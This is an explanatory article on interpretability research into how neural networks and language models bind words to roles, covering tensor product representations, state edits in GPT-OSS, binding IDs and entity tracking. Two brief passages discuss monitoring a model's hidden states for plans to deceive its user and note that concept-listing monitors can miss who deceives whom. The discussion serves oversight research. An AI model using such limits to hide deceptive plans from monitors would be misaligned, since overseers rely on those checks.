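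Thomas McCoy and others introduced the method in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018). They found that TPRs very closely approximated recurrent networks trained on artificial data, but warned that existing ways of training sentence vectors might not produce robust structure. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Paul Soulos and others replaced the hand-picked roles with roles that a second network learned. They also began editing states by exchanging one binding for another. The 2026 experiments return to hand-picked roles because McCoy and colleagues wanted cases where they already had a good idea of the structure, so that they could study how networks encode it.

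### Five role schemes

The first experiments compared five schemes. These are the roles that each assigns to the letters of *Q M Z C*:

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from the left | first | second | third | fourth |
| from the right | fourth-last | third-last | second-last | last |
| from both ends | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
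| neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
| bag of words | present | present | present | present |

McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. Interleaving takes letters from the two ends in turn, so *Q M Z V R* becomes *Q R M V Z*. One kind was a transformer whose decoder had access to only one of the encoder's vectors, so that vector had to hold the whole list. They trained ten networks of each kind on each task.

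Counting from both ends worked for all twelve combinations, with an average accuracy of 0.973 for one and above 0.99 for the rest. The bag of words did badly every time. Counting from the left generally worked better for networks that copied, and counting from the right for networks that reversed.

The number of roles doesn't explain these results. The neighbours scheme has 729 possible roles and always did worse than counting from both ends, which has 21. However, a richer scheme can do well because it contains a simpler one. Counting from both ends includes counting from the left, so its success doesn't show that a network records both positions.

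McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task whose answer doesn't depend on the order of the input. Here the bag of words worked reasonably well. The networks apparently encoded order mainly when the task required it.

### What the full stop contains

McCoy and colleagues studied seven open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS. Because a language model doesn't produce a single vector for a sentence, they used its state at the full stop, the first position where a model that processes text from left to right can have information about the whole sentence.

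These models have no component that reconstructs a sentence from the state at its full stop, so the researchers trained a small transformer to do it. It perfectly reconstructed every sentence like *the spy helped the poet*, and typically more than 85% of noun lists and more than 50% of complex sentences. They then gave the transformer the formula's vectors in place of the models' states.

For the simple sentences, a scheme with the roles subject, verb and object again gave perfect reconstructions. This isn't evidence of grammar, because the subject was always the second word, so "subject" and "second word" were two names for the same role.

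The complex sentences included passives and relative clauses, so a word's position no longer matched its grammatical role. One scheme counted positions from both ends of the sentence, and another used the chain of grammatical relations that connects each word to the main verb. Counting positions did substantially better in these tests, and it was still the best scheme when McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to write out the sentence's parse.

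The state for the full stop is therefore closer to a record of each word's position than to a parse. That record is enough to work out the grammar later, as the new decoders had to do. But its roles are not the ones DisCoCat would use to connect words.

For complex sentences, the decoders also did better with the formula's vectors than with the language models' own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a symbolic structure but realises it imperfectly, and that the formula provides a clean version. The decoder had trained only on the model's own states, so it must have learned to use something the formula's vectors share with those states. But the formula starts from the actual words and positions, so it can restore details the model's state had lost.

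Hidden states contain information about who acted and who was acted on, as well as about word order. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, wrote sentences in which these roles varied independently of word order. Linear probes on the full hidden states of three language models identified the roles almost perfectly, even for pairs of people that the probes had not been trained on.

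The probes failed on a small part of the state, made up of directions that make the model more likely to produce particular words. They did worse there than on a random subspace of the same size. Researchers have proposed monitoring this part for signs of dangerous plans. But Dawlah and colleagues note that the same concepts appear whether the model plans to deceive its user or the user plans to deceive the model, so a monitor would also need to detect who plays which role.

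### Replacing the states of GPT-OSS

The decoders for full stops were new, so their success doesn't show that a language model itself uses the bindings. McCoy and colleagues therefore had GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, answer from the formula's vectors. They used only one model because the experiments took over 3,000 hours on graphics processors.

The six tasks were arithmetic with three numbers, syllogisms, short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. The researchers replaced the model's states for every word and symbol of the problem, at every layer, and left unchanged only the states for the parts of the prompt that were the same every time.

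In the best scheme, each word's state contains a binding for that word and for every word before it. In *the spy helped the poet*, the state for *helped* would contain *helped* as the verb and *spy* in the role "subject noun, as represented at the verb". The roles depended on the task. In the Python programs, for example, a role could be the second letter of the list called *y*.

GPT-OSS did almost as well with this scheme as with its own states on all six tasks. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes that put only one binding in each state did worse, which suggests that the states combine information about several words.

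For the arithmetic expression −2 + 3 × −4, the formula adds one vector for the 3 and another for the 4, but no part of that vector sum depends on both digits. The vectors encode where the numbers are, not their product, so GPT-OSS must do the multiplication as it produces the answer.

On the three rewriting tasks, grammatical roles did only slightly better than positions counted from both ends, and the grammatical scheme had more roles (1,130 versus 993 for passives). The substitutions therefore don't show whether the bindings are grammatical.

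### Moving "polite"

If a state is a sum of bindings, subtracting one binding and adding another should change the input that the state represents:

state for *Q M Z* − W(f_Z ⊗ r_third) + W(f_U ⊗ r_third) ≈ state for *Q M U*

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 90.3%. Some of the edits replaced a filler. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

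Other edits changed a word's role. The researchers started with *The economists stopped the polite tourists*, subtracted *polite* as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read *The polite economists stopped the tourists*. In the present-tense task, accuracy was 0.980 for moving adjectives, 0.958 for relative clauses and 0.892 for prepositional phrases.

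These edits also changed the states of later words, since the scheme assumes that those states also contain information about *polite*. When the edits changed only the states of the target words, replacing a filler usually worked almost as well, but moving a word worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about its role over several words.

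An edit that moves *polite* might still work by changing its position in the string of words. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared moves such as these:

- *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian* becomes *The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian*.
- *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian* becomes *The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian*.

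In both cases, *popular* moves from fifth place to eighth. But in one it moves from a phrase attached to the subject into the object, and in the other from the object into a phrase attached to it. The researchers swapped the edits, applying each to the other sentence. If only position mattered, the swapped edits would work just as well as the matching ones. The table gives the accuracy for each of the two sentences in a pair:

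| Task | Phrase attached to the noun | Adjective moves | Matching edits | Swapped edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passive | prepositional phrase | later | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| passive | prepositional phrase | earlier | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| passive | relative clause | later | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| passive | relative clause | earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.07 |
| present tense | prepositional phrase | later | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
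| present tense | prepositional phrase | earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| present tense | relative clause | later | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.38 |
| present tense | relative clause | earlier | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.61 |

The swapped edits almost never worked with prepositional phrases, so these edits depend on grammatical structure. With relative clauses, the swapped edits worked up to 61% of the time, so position may also play a part there.

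This is the best evidence in these experiments that a language model binds words to grammatical roles. It seems to conflict with the results for full stops, but GPT-OSS had to find the subject and object to write a passive, whereas the full-stop experiment didn't require doing anything with the sentences. Language models may bind words to whatever roles a task requires, as the small networks did with letters.

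### Pairs the formula had never seen

A formula with this many parameters can fit well for the wrong reason. The simple sentences in the full-stop experiment used 96 fillers (80 nouns and 16 verbs) and three roles. The formula represented each filler and each role as a vector with 100 entries, so every filler could have its own entry, and so could every role. W would then be a lookup table with a separate vector for each filler-role pair, and the formula would be no different from a sum of unrelated concepts.

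To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the formula. For example, the fitting data might include C in other places and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. They then tested the formula on lists that contained the withheld pairs.

They compared the results with the best score possible without systematic binding. Suppose *A M C D Q W* has unseen pairs in the first, third and fourth places. Someone who recognised the familiar pairs could place M, Q and W, then guess the order of A, C and D, with a one in 3! = 6 chance of being right. For n unseen pairs the baseline is 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two pairs, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five. For a single unseen pair it is 1, because only one place is left for the remaining letter, so accuracy on those examples can't demonstrate systematic binding.

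The formula clearly beat the baseline in almost every case with several unseen pairs. The exceptions were the ordinary transformers trained to interleave letters, the first layer of some language models, and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. On the tuning examples, which had two unseen pairs, accuracy in arithmetic was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. It was 0.94 for syllogisms and 1.00 for the other four tasks.

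McCoy and colleagues allow that noise could cause failures of this kind. But for arithmetic, I think the good fit and the successful edits could still have relied on a separate vector for each number in each place.

The successes often depended on a penalty for using more entries in the formula's filler and role vectors than necessary. For three of the language models, accuracy on full-stop examples with five unseen pairs was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The penalty makes the formula less likely to act as a lookup table, but it can't supply vectors for unseen pairs unless the network's own vectors follow a pattern. To check this, the researchers built an encoder with a random, unrelated vector for each pair. The formula fitted it well on seen pairs and failed completely on unseen ones.

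The networks had trained on all the pairs that were withheld from the formula. Networks often do badly with combinations they haven't trained on. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained on *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that networks may form systematic vectors only for combinations that occur in training.

### Four methods from one formula

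If the formula describes a network's states, it should also predict what other interpretability methods find in them. Zhang and McCoy tested this on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed six digits, and on six transformers (three language models and three embedding models) that read sentences like *the actor will see the chef*. For the sentences, the formula accounted for 90% to 94% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors and 64% to 74% of the variation in the language models' states at the full stop.

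Additive analogies follow from it directly. Write ⟨2 1 7⟩ for the network's state after reading those digits:

⟨2 1 7⟩ = W(f₂ ⊗ r_first + f₁ ⊗ r_second + f₇ ⊗ r_third) + b

⟨2 5 7⟩ = W(f₂ ⊗ r_first + f₅ ⊗ r_second + f₇ ⊗ r_third) + b

Subtracting one from the other leaves only the digit that changed:

⟨2 5 7⟩ − ⟨2 1 7⟩ = W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r_second)

Since the 2 and the 7 have dropped out, ⟨3 5 0⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ gives the same result. Therefore:

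⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = ⟨2 5 7⟩

In the digit networks, the vector on the left was closest to the correct sequence 99.2% of the time. Sentences followed the same pattern. In ModernBERT, an embedding model, replacing one subject with another shifted the embeddings of different sentences in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.89 between the shifts. The formula's predicted shifts had an average cosine of 0.94 with the actual ones.

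A linear probe for the subject amounts to unbinding. We undo W, multiply by the subject's unbinding vector, and compare the result with each filler's vector. Each step is linear, so Zhang and McCoy could combine them into one matrix and use it as a probe without training. For EmbeddingGemma, this constructed probe identified the subject 100% of the time and a trained probe 99.8%. For ModernBERT, the figures were 89.6% and 99.3%.

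Constructed probes also tended to do badly where trained ones did. In one network that reversed digits, a trained probe identified the first digit 58.7% of the time and the constructed probe 57.3%. But when Zhang and McCoy replaced the network's state with the formula's vector, the whole output was correct 99.96% of the time. A sum of bindings can therefore describe a state well even when a linear probe can't reliably read each binding from it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* draws this distinction.

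A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will have a clear meaning. Zhang and McCoy used the formula to build an autoencoder with one feature for each of the 159 word–role pairs in their sentences. It accounted for 92% to 99% of the variation, compared with 97% to 99% for ordinary sparse autoencoders. Its features matched the pairs better, but it was built with those pairs specified in advance.

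An ordinary autoencoder would list *actor as subject* and *actor as object* as two unrelated features. Under the TPR hypothesis, both contain the same vector for *actor*, but the list wouldn't show this.

The fourth method, activation patching, copies a state from one run of a model into another. Given *the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the*, a model should continue with *actor*. Copying the right state from a run that began with *the linguist* should make it continue with *linguist*. Zhang and McCoy instead used the formula to calculate the change to the state as W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject). Across the layers and word positions of three language models, the effects of the two methods correlated at 0.9998 or higher. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because at each layer most positions should have little effect with either method.

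They also tested unseen pairs by withholding seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. The formula accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors for sentences with unseen pairs, and 97.3% for other new sentences. This test is easier than the one with several, because 4,900 of the 5,145 sentences contained only one unseen pair.

OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Earlier work had shown that linear probes could read from its states whether each of the 64 squares was empty and, if not, whose piece was on it. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) treated the squares as roles and their contents as fillers, and found that the linear directions had parts in common. A probe that shared vectors between squares reached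 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, the same accuracy as separate probes with 98,304.

But much of this reduction doesn't depend on sharing. Three probabilities that add up to 1 need only two directions for each square, which alone reduces the total to 65,536. The rest comes from giving each of the 64 squares a vector with 52 entries. Lee and colleagues also edited the model's states, and its predicted moves changed as intended with almost no errors. But edits based on the separate probes worked about as well.

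### Verbs as fillers

These results support the binding tradition, in which a vector records which item fills which role, but they do not show that verbs act as tensors on their arguments. The formula binds *chase* to the verb role just as it binds *cats* to the object role, and the vector each word adds does not depend on the other words. In DisCoCat, by contrast, the verb's tensor determines what the nouns contribute.

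The analogies are some evidence against verb tensors. Zhang and McCoy replaced the subject in pairs of sentences that could differ in their verb, their object or both. In a type-driven model, each verb would generally transform the subject in its own way, so the resulting shifts should differ more between sentences than they did in ModernBERT. But the comparison used cosines, which ignore length, so it would miss a verb that only lengthened or shortened the shift. In the language models, the formula also left 26% to 36% of the variation unexplained. Some of that could come from interactions between verbs and nouns, just as CLIP's pairings of colours with shapes were in the part that a sum of concepts missed.

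Some information involves more than two items. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* criticises earlier work for studying only pairs of an entity and an attribute, such as *Alice* and *Laos*, and leaving out the relation between them. A TPR can include the relation by using a combined role, such as "where Alice lives", but the relation is then part of the role rather than a function that turns *Alice* into *Laos*.

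The language tasks also depended little on the verb's meaning. To reconstruct a sentence, make it passive or put it in the present tense, a model has to identify the subject and choose the right form of the verb. An additive formula could pass all these tests even if the model combined verbs and nouns differently when it had to distinguish drawing a sword from drawing attention.

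## Does finding the structure reveal the algorithm?

Finding the structure does not by itself reveal the algorithm. Many different computations could produce a hidden state that matches a sum of role–filler bindings, just as different sorting methods produce the same sorted list. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than studying how feathers grow. They don't claim that networks calculate tensor products, and they leave to future work how networks produce the structure, how later layers process it and how it arises during training.

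To put *the spy helped the poet* in the passive, GPT-OSS normally has to work out which noun is the subject. Their experiments can't show how it does this, because the researchers replaced the model's states with vectors calculated from each word's role, and a parsing program they wrote had already assigned those roles.

### What a good fit leaves open

A role scheme that counts positions from both ends can fit a network that counts only from the left. The scheme assigns different roles to the third letter of a four-letter list and the third letter of a six-letter list, but the formula can give both roles the same vector. One could find out which distinctions a network makes by removing distinctions from the formula one at a time until its vectors stop working. McCoy and colleagues describe this procedure but didn't carry it out because they claim only that some tensor product representation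 (TPR) fits, which is a fair reason as far as that general claim goes.

The fit also leaves open which kind of multiplication the network uses. In holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate introduced in 1991, a binding is no longer than the vectors that go into it. With two entries, binding (a, b) to (c, d) gives (ac + bd, ad + bc). Both entries are sums of entries of the tensor product, so the matrix W in the fitted formula can calculate them. Let *dog* be (1, 5), *cat* (4, 0), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, *dogs chase cats* becomes:

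(1, 5) + (0, 4) = (1, 9)

Unbinding the subject now returns (1, 9), which isn't the vector for any word. Its cosine is almost 1 with *dog* and 0.11 with *cat*, so a network could still find the subject by comparing the result with the word vectors. A full TPR returns the vector for *dog*, (1, 5), exactly, so it doesn't need this comparison. The same formula therefore fits two schemes that require different algorithms. McCoy and colleagues reply that they are committed only to the broader idea of binding by multiplication and then adding the results.

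The formula even covers a state that involves no multiplication between filler and role. Suppose the filler is 2 and the role is 3, written as (2, 1) and (3, 1). Their tensor product has rows (6, 2) and (3, 1). If W adds the 2 in the first row to the 3 in the second and drops the other entries, the result is 5, the sum of filler and role. A sum is enough when a state holds only one pair, but with several pairs it doesn't show which filler goes with which role. States that hold several pairs therefore provide better evidence of multiplication.

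Another limit is that the researchers chose the roles by hand and used text built from templates. The arithmetic problems, for example, all had the form *a × b + c* or *a + b × c*, with whole numbers from −9 to 9. McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose familiar settings, but they expect ordinary text to require a method that finds its own roles, like the one Soulos and others developed.

The method can fail. A neural network can in principle learn almost any function, while a tensor product representation with a given set of roles is very restricted, and some sensible role schemes fitted badly. A close fit therefore rules out many representations, but it doesn't show which computation produced the one that remains, or what the network does with it next.

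### One step or two?

Suppose a model correctly gives the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*. It may first find the author, John Boyne, and then his birth year, 1971. Or it may have learned to go straight from the title to the year. If x is the title, f finds a book's author and g finds a person's birth year, both methods output g(f(x)), but only the first computes f(x).

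Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer in 18 tasks of this kind. The tasks included recalling facts about films and companies, translating a word's opposite, doing arithmetic, reversing strings and naming colours. Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs and final answers, followed by a new input. The prompts didn't mention the intermediate step.

Khandelwal and Pavlick's main tool was the logit lens. A language model's last operation turns its final hidden state into a score for every word, and the logit lens applies the same operation to the states of earlier layers. If *John Boyne* ranks high in the middle layers and *1971* only later, the model has probably taken two steps. The researchers scored the appearance of the intermediate answer (here *John Boyne*) as one divided by its best rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1.

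Llama 3 3B, a small open model, did both. When it had to give the opposite of *bogus* in Spanish, the English word *authentic* appeared before *auténtico*. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually didn't appear at all. Even the similar tasks (x + 10) × 2 and (x + 100) × 2 gave different patterns. Most individual examples fell clearly on one side, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

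We can't tell from a correct answer which method the model used, because accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer was present (r² = 0.22). The geometry of the task was a better predictor. The intermediate answer tended to be missing when the task amounted to adding a fixed vector. This relationship accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks, but only 30% when Khandelwal and Pavlick read the states with a different method.

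An intermediate answer could appear without the model using it, so they also copied states between tasks that share a first step. They took a state from a run translating one word's opposite into German and put it into a run translating another word's opposite into Spanish. If the state carries the first word's opposite, the model should now translate that opposite into Spanish. That Spanish answer became more likely, which is evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. The German answer also became more likely, so the state carried more than the English opposite. In the arithmetic tasks, the copied state seemed to carry mainly the other problem's final answer.

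The evidence for direct computation is weaker because it rests on the logit lens not finding something, such as a director's name. The logit lens detects only what the model's last operation could turn into a word, so the name could be present in another form.

### Binding with tags

Experiments on how models retrieve information from a text come closer to identifying an algorithm. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) used short texts about where people live. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city.

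They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, called a binding ID. It adds the first tag to its states for *Alice* and *France* and the second to its states for *Bob* and *Thailand*. Each tag consists of two vectors, one for people and one for countries. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with the matching tag.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 examples. They then used it to exchange the tags in the states of LLaMA-30B. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that the original text supports:

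| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| people only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model put Alice in Bangkok, and swapping both sets undid the change. This is what we would expect if the model matches tags. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. Changing the apparent positions of the states in the text also made little difference, so the tags are not just the words' locations.

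Tags estimated on one task also worked on another. With three pairs in the text, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the task's own tags with tags estimated from sentences about people and the fruit they like. Accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the original tags and 0.33 for guessing.

The additive model is enough here because each state holds one word and one tag. Two words are bound when their states share a tag, so no single vector has to contain the whole pair. Unlike a grammatical role, the tag records that *Alice* and *France* belong together but not that Alice lives in France.

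Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in multiple-choice questions that listed the options first, such as *A: Negative* and *C: Positive*. They replaced the states at the end of the word *Negative* with those from a prompt that gave it the other letter. Tulu-13B, a model related to LLaMA, then mostly answered as if the letters had been swapped. A tag for "first option" would have been the same in both prompts, so the model must have stored the letter itself with the option. Evidently, the same kind of network can solve similar problems in more than one way.

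### Longer lists

Most of these experiments used only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups of words and found that no single method explained how models retrieved them. They distinguished three:

- a positional mechanism, which looks for a place in the list, such as the second pair;
- a lexical mechanism, which looks for the group containing the word in the question;
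- a reflexive mechanism, which uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

They separated the three by copying the model's state at the end of one prompt into another. The first prompt asked *What does Ann love?* and the second asked *What does Tim love?* The lists were:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea |
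| second prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea |

Without the copied state, the answer to the second prompt is *tea*. With it, the answer becomes *jam* if the state means "second pair", *ale* if it means "Ann", and *pie* if it points to *pie*.

In Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism explained nearly all the answers at the two ends of a 20-group list, but only about 20% of those in the middle, where the model often chose a group near the correct position. The other two mechanisms were more precise, and which one mattered more depended on the order of the words within a group. In *Ann loves pie*, the state for *Ann* can't contain information about *pie*, because the model processes text from left to right. The model therefore can't answer *Who loves pie?* by looking for information about pie in the state for *Ann*, so it needs a pointer.

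It is hard to tell whether a state copied from one prompt to another contains the answer or only a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the first prompt so that its answer was *cod*, a word that didn't appear in the second. If the copied state had contained the answer, the model would have answered *cod*, but it didn't. It did answer *cod* when they copied the state from one layer later. The earlier state had apparently contained only a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the second prompt.

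A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The positional mechanism had worked well on short lists, but alone it scored 0.44, worse than assigning every group the same probability (0.50). A rule that fits short examples can therefore be badly incomplete, even for a model that uses it. The broad pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

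*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for two of these signals in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from earlier tokens to determine which earlier tokens to take information from. The paper finds separate subspaces for order and word identity, in which matching queries and keys align.

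### When the text changes

Binding is harder to track when a text changes what belongs with what. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, described three boxes to models. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then includes an instruction to swap the items in R and S, followed by a question about what Box R contains.

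A model could reach the answer *sock* by updating its record of the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap. It could also reach that answer by keeping the original record, storing the swap, and applying it only when the question comes.

Oh and Demberg copied states between runs to trace where information went. The model retrieved *sock* directly from its original mention. If the model had updated its record, information about the sock should have passed through its later states for the boxes. Information about which boxes had been swapped took a separate route, through the sentence about the swap to the end of the prompt. The model therefore seems to work out the new pairing when it has to answer.

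They then looked for the attention heads responsible. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the whole model and an average of 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

One group of these heads selected the place to attend to. Oh and Demberg made these heads attend to the place that held the answer in another prompt. The score for *rabbit*, which was in that place in the original prompt, rose by 6.79, while the score for *egg*, a control object from a different prompt, rose by only 0.26. The heads had therefore passed on a location, not an object. Llama models also reassigned the boxes at the end, but carried the binding information mainly in their keys, whereas Gemma models used both queries and keys.

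These experiments suggest how a structural search could fail on a model that answers correctly. Someone looking for a binding of *sock* to Box R just after the swap might find none, because the model hadn't yet combined the two pieces of information. A formula based on the original contents might fit the same states very well and still give the wrong answer.

### Roles that a list of concepts misses

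Interpretability tools often describe a hidden state by listing the concepts active in it. One such tool reads only the word subspace, the small set of directions that make a model more likely to produce particular words. Wes Gurnee and others identified this subspace in July 2026 but left open whether it records who does what to whom. Dawlah and colleagues tested this on three models, using sentences like *The doctor treated the lawyer* and *The doctor was treated by the lawyer*.

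The table shows how accurately linear probes identified the roles from the state at the end of the sentence. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Part of the state | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole state | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| everything outside the word subspace | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| random subspace of the same size | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| word subspace | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

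These scores are for pairs of people that also appeared in the probes' training data. When Dawlah and colleagues held out a pair, accuracy with the whole state was only 0.59 to 0.64 at the person's own word, and fell below chance at the end of the sentence. They attribute the below-chance result to how they set up the probes.

Poor transfer to new pairs doesn't rule out a TPR. Exchanging the roles of a doctor and a nurse changes a TPR by:

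(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient)

Swapping the roles of a driver and a passenger changes the tensor representation by (driver − passenger) ⊗ (agent − patient), where the agent acts and the patient is acted on. A linear probe trained on one pair of people has no reason to detect the swap in another pair unless the two pairs differ in similar ways. But a probe would also have no reason to transfer between pairs if each person in each role had a separate, unrelated vector. The high scores therefore show that the information is present without showing what form it takes.

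Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by pushing the states along fitted role directions. They asked the model who did the treating and measured the log-odds of it answering *doctor* rather than the other person. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing towards "agent" raised the log-odds by 0.94 and pushing towards "patient" lowered them by 0.99. Pushing along a random direction had almost no effect.

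This could still mean only that the push makes the model more likely to output *doctor*. In one set of sentences, the preference was +8.75 for *The doctor treated the lawyer* and −2.38 for *The lawyer treated the doctor*, a gap of 11.13. A push that adds the same amount to both leaves the gap unchanged, while one that overwrites the doctor's role should shrink it. In all three models, the push changed the gap no more than a push along the direction for someone not in the sentence did. Steering can therefore change the role given in a model's output without showing that the underlying binding has changed.

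The edits may have been too weak. As a check, Dawlah and colleagues tried to swap one occupation for another within the word subspace, but this did not change the answers in any of the models.

Removing the ten most active word directions gave one positive result, in Gemma-3-27B-IT. Removing them at the person's own word lowered accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, but the model still identified which person matched a professional cue 92% of the time. Removing a random subspace did almost no harm. Qwen3.6-27B showed no comparable damage. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell on both roles and professional cues, so the damage wasn't specific to binding.

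Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, and it is also larger than Gemma-3-12B, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Working out who did the treating may require the vector for *doctor* even if the role is stored elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that the model's word subspace stores the roles.

A tool that lists active concepts would list *doctor*, *lawyer* and *treated* whether the doctor treated the lawyer or the lawyer treated the doctor. It would have the same problem with the earlier example of deception. A monitor could look for the roles in the rest of the state, but the poor transfer between pairs suggests that a simple probe trained on a few examples wouldn't be reliable on others. Jiahai Feng and others have instead tried probes for whole propositions.

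If a model combines its information only when it has to produce an answer, as in the swapped boxes, even a tool that reads bindings correctly could be applied too early to find them.

These results also matter when searching for a model's intermediate answers. The logit lens translates the model's internal states into its output words, so an intermediate answer such as a film director's name could be missing from the lens's list of words but present elsewhere, as roles are.

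### Why new combinations can still fail

Networks often fail to handle familiar words in new roles, which we might not expect if they encode words and roles systematically. In SCAN, a benchmark that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, networks must translate commands such as *jump twice* into sequences of actions. Some of its tests use a familiar verb in combinations missing from the training data. In COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, networks must give the meanings of English sentences. It includes the *hedgehog* test mentioned earlier. Networks trained from scratch did poorly on both benchmarks.

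McCoy and colleagues explain how compositional vectors and poor generalisation can go together, using word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors. Word2vec became famous for analogies such as *king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen*. With invented vectors, this could be:

(5, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 4) = (5, 4)

But word2vec is a lookup table with a separate vector for each word. Training moved *queen* to (5, 4) because of the contexts where the word appears. If the training text had never contained *queen*, its vector would have stayed where it started, perhaps at (−2, 3), and the analogy would have failed. The table has a compositional pattern, but no rule that extends the pattern to a new word.

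Something similar could happen with *hedgehog* as an object. The earlier test with withheld pairs can't settle whether it does, because the networks themselves had learned those pairs. McCoy and colleagues use word2vec to illustrate what is possible, and transformers are more than lookup tables.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the training data of the networks themselves. They trained small transformers to complete patterns. After an ABA example such as *cup hat cup*, the network should continue *pen box* with *pen*. After an ABB example such as *cup hat hat*, it should continue with *box*.

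The small networks developed attention heads that recorded whether the example's third word repeated the first or the second, whatever the words were. Earlier work had found similar heads in large language models, but those models used further heads to apply the rule and fetch the answer. The small networks instead appeared to rotate the hidden state so that the right word ended up where the output layer could read it. Finding the same abstract representation in two models therefore didn't mean that they used it in the same way.

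To measure how far a network relied on this representation, Li and Webb replaced the vector for one pattern with the vector for the other. They then counted how often the network's answer switched to match. Success depended on the variety of the training data:

| Change in training | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| from 200 examples to 100,000 | from near 0% to 100% |
| from 100 words to 500, with two patterns | from 5% to near 100% |
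| from two patterns to ten, with 100 words | from 5% to 95% |
| from words in either role to words in only one | from 98% to near 0% |

In the last row, some words always played role A and others always played role B. The networks still scored almost perfectly on new examples that followed this pattern. But when Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with larger vocabularies handled the reversal. So a high score on new examples is not enough to show that a network has learned the rule if the words keep the same roles.

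Longer training also helped. With small vocabularies, some networks first solved the task without the abstract representation and developed it only much later. The architecture mattered less. Li and Webb found the same signs in transformers stripped of features that seemed useful for symbols, and even in plain networks with no attention.

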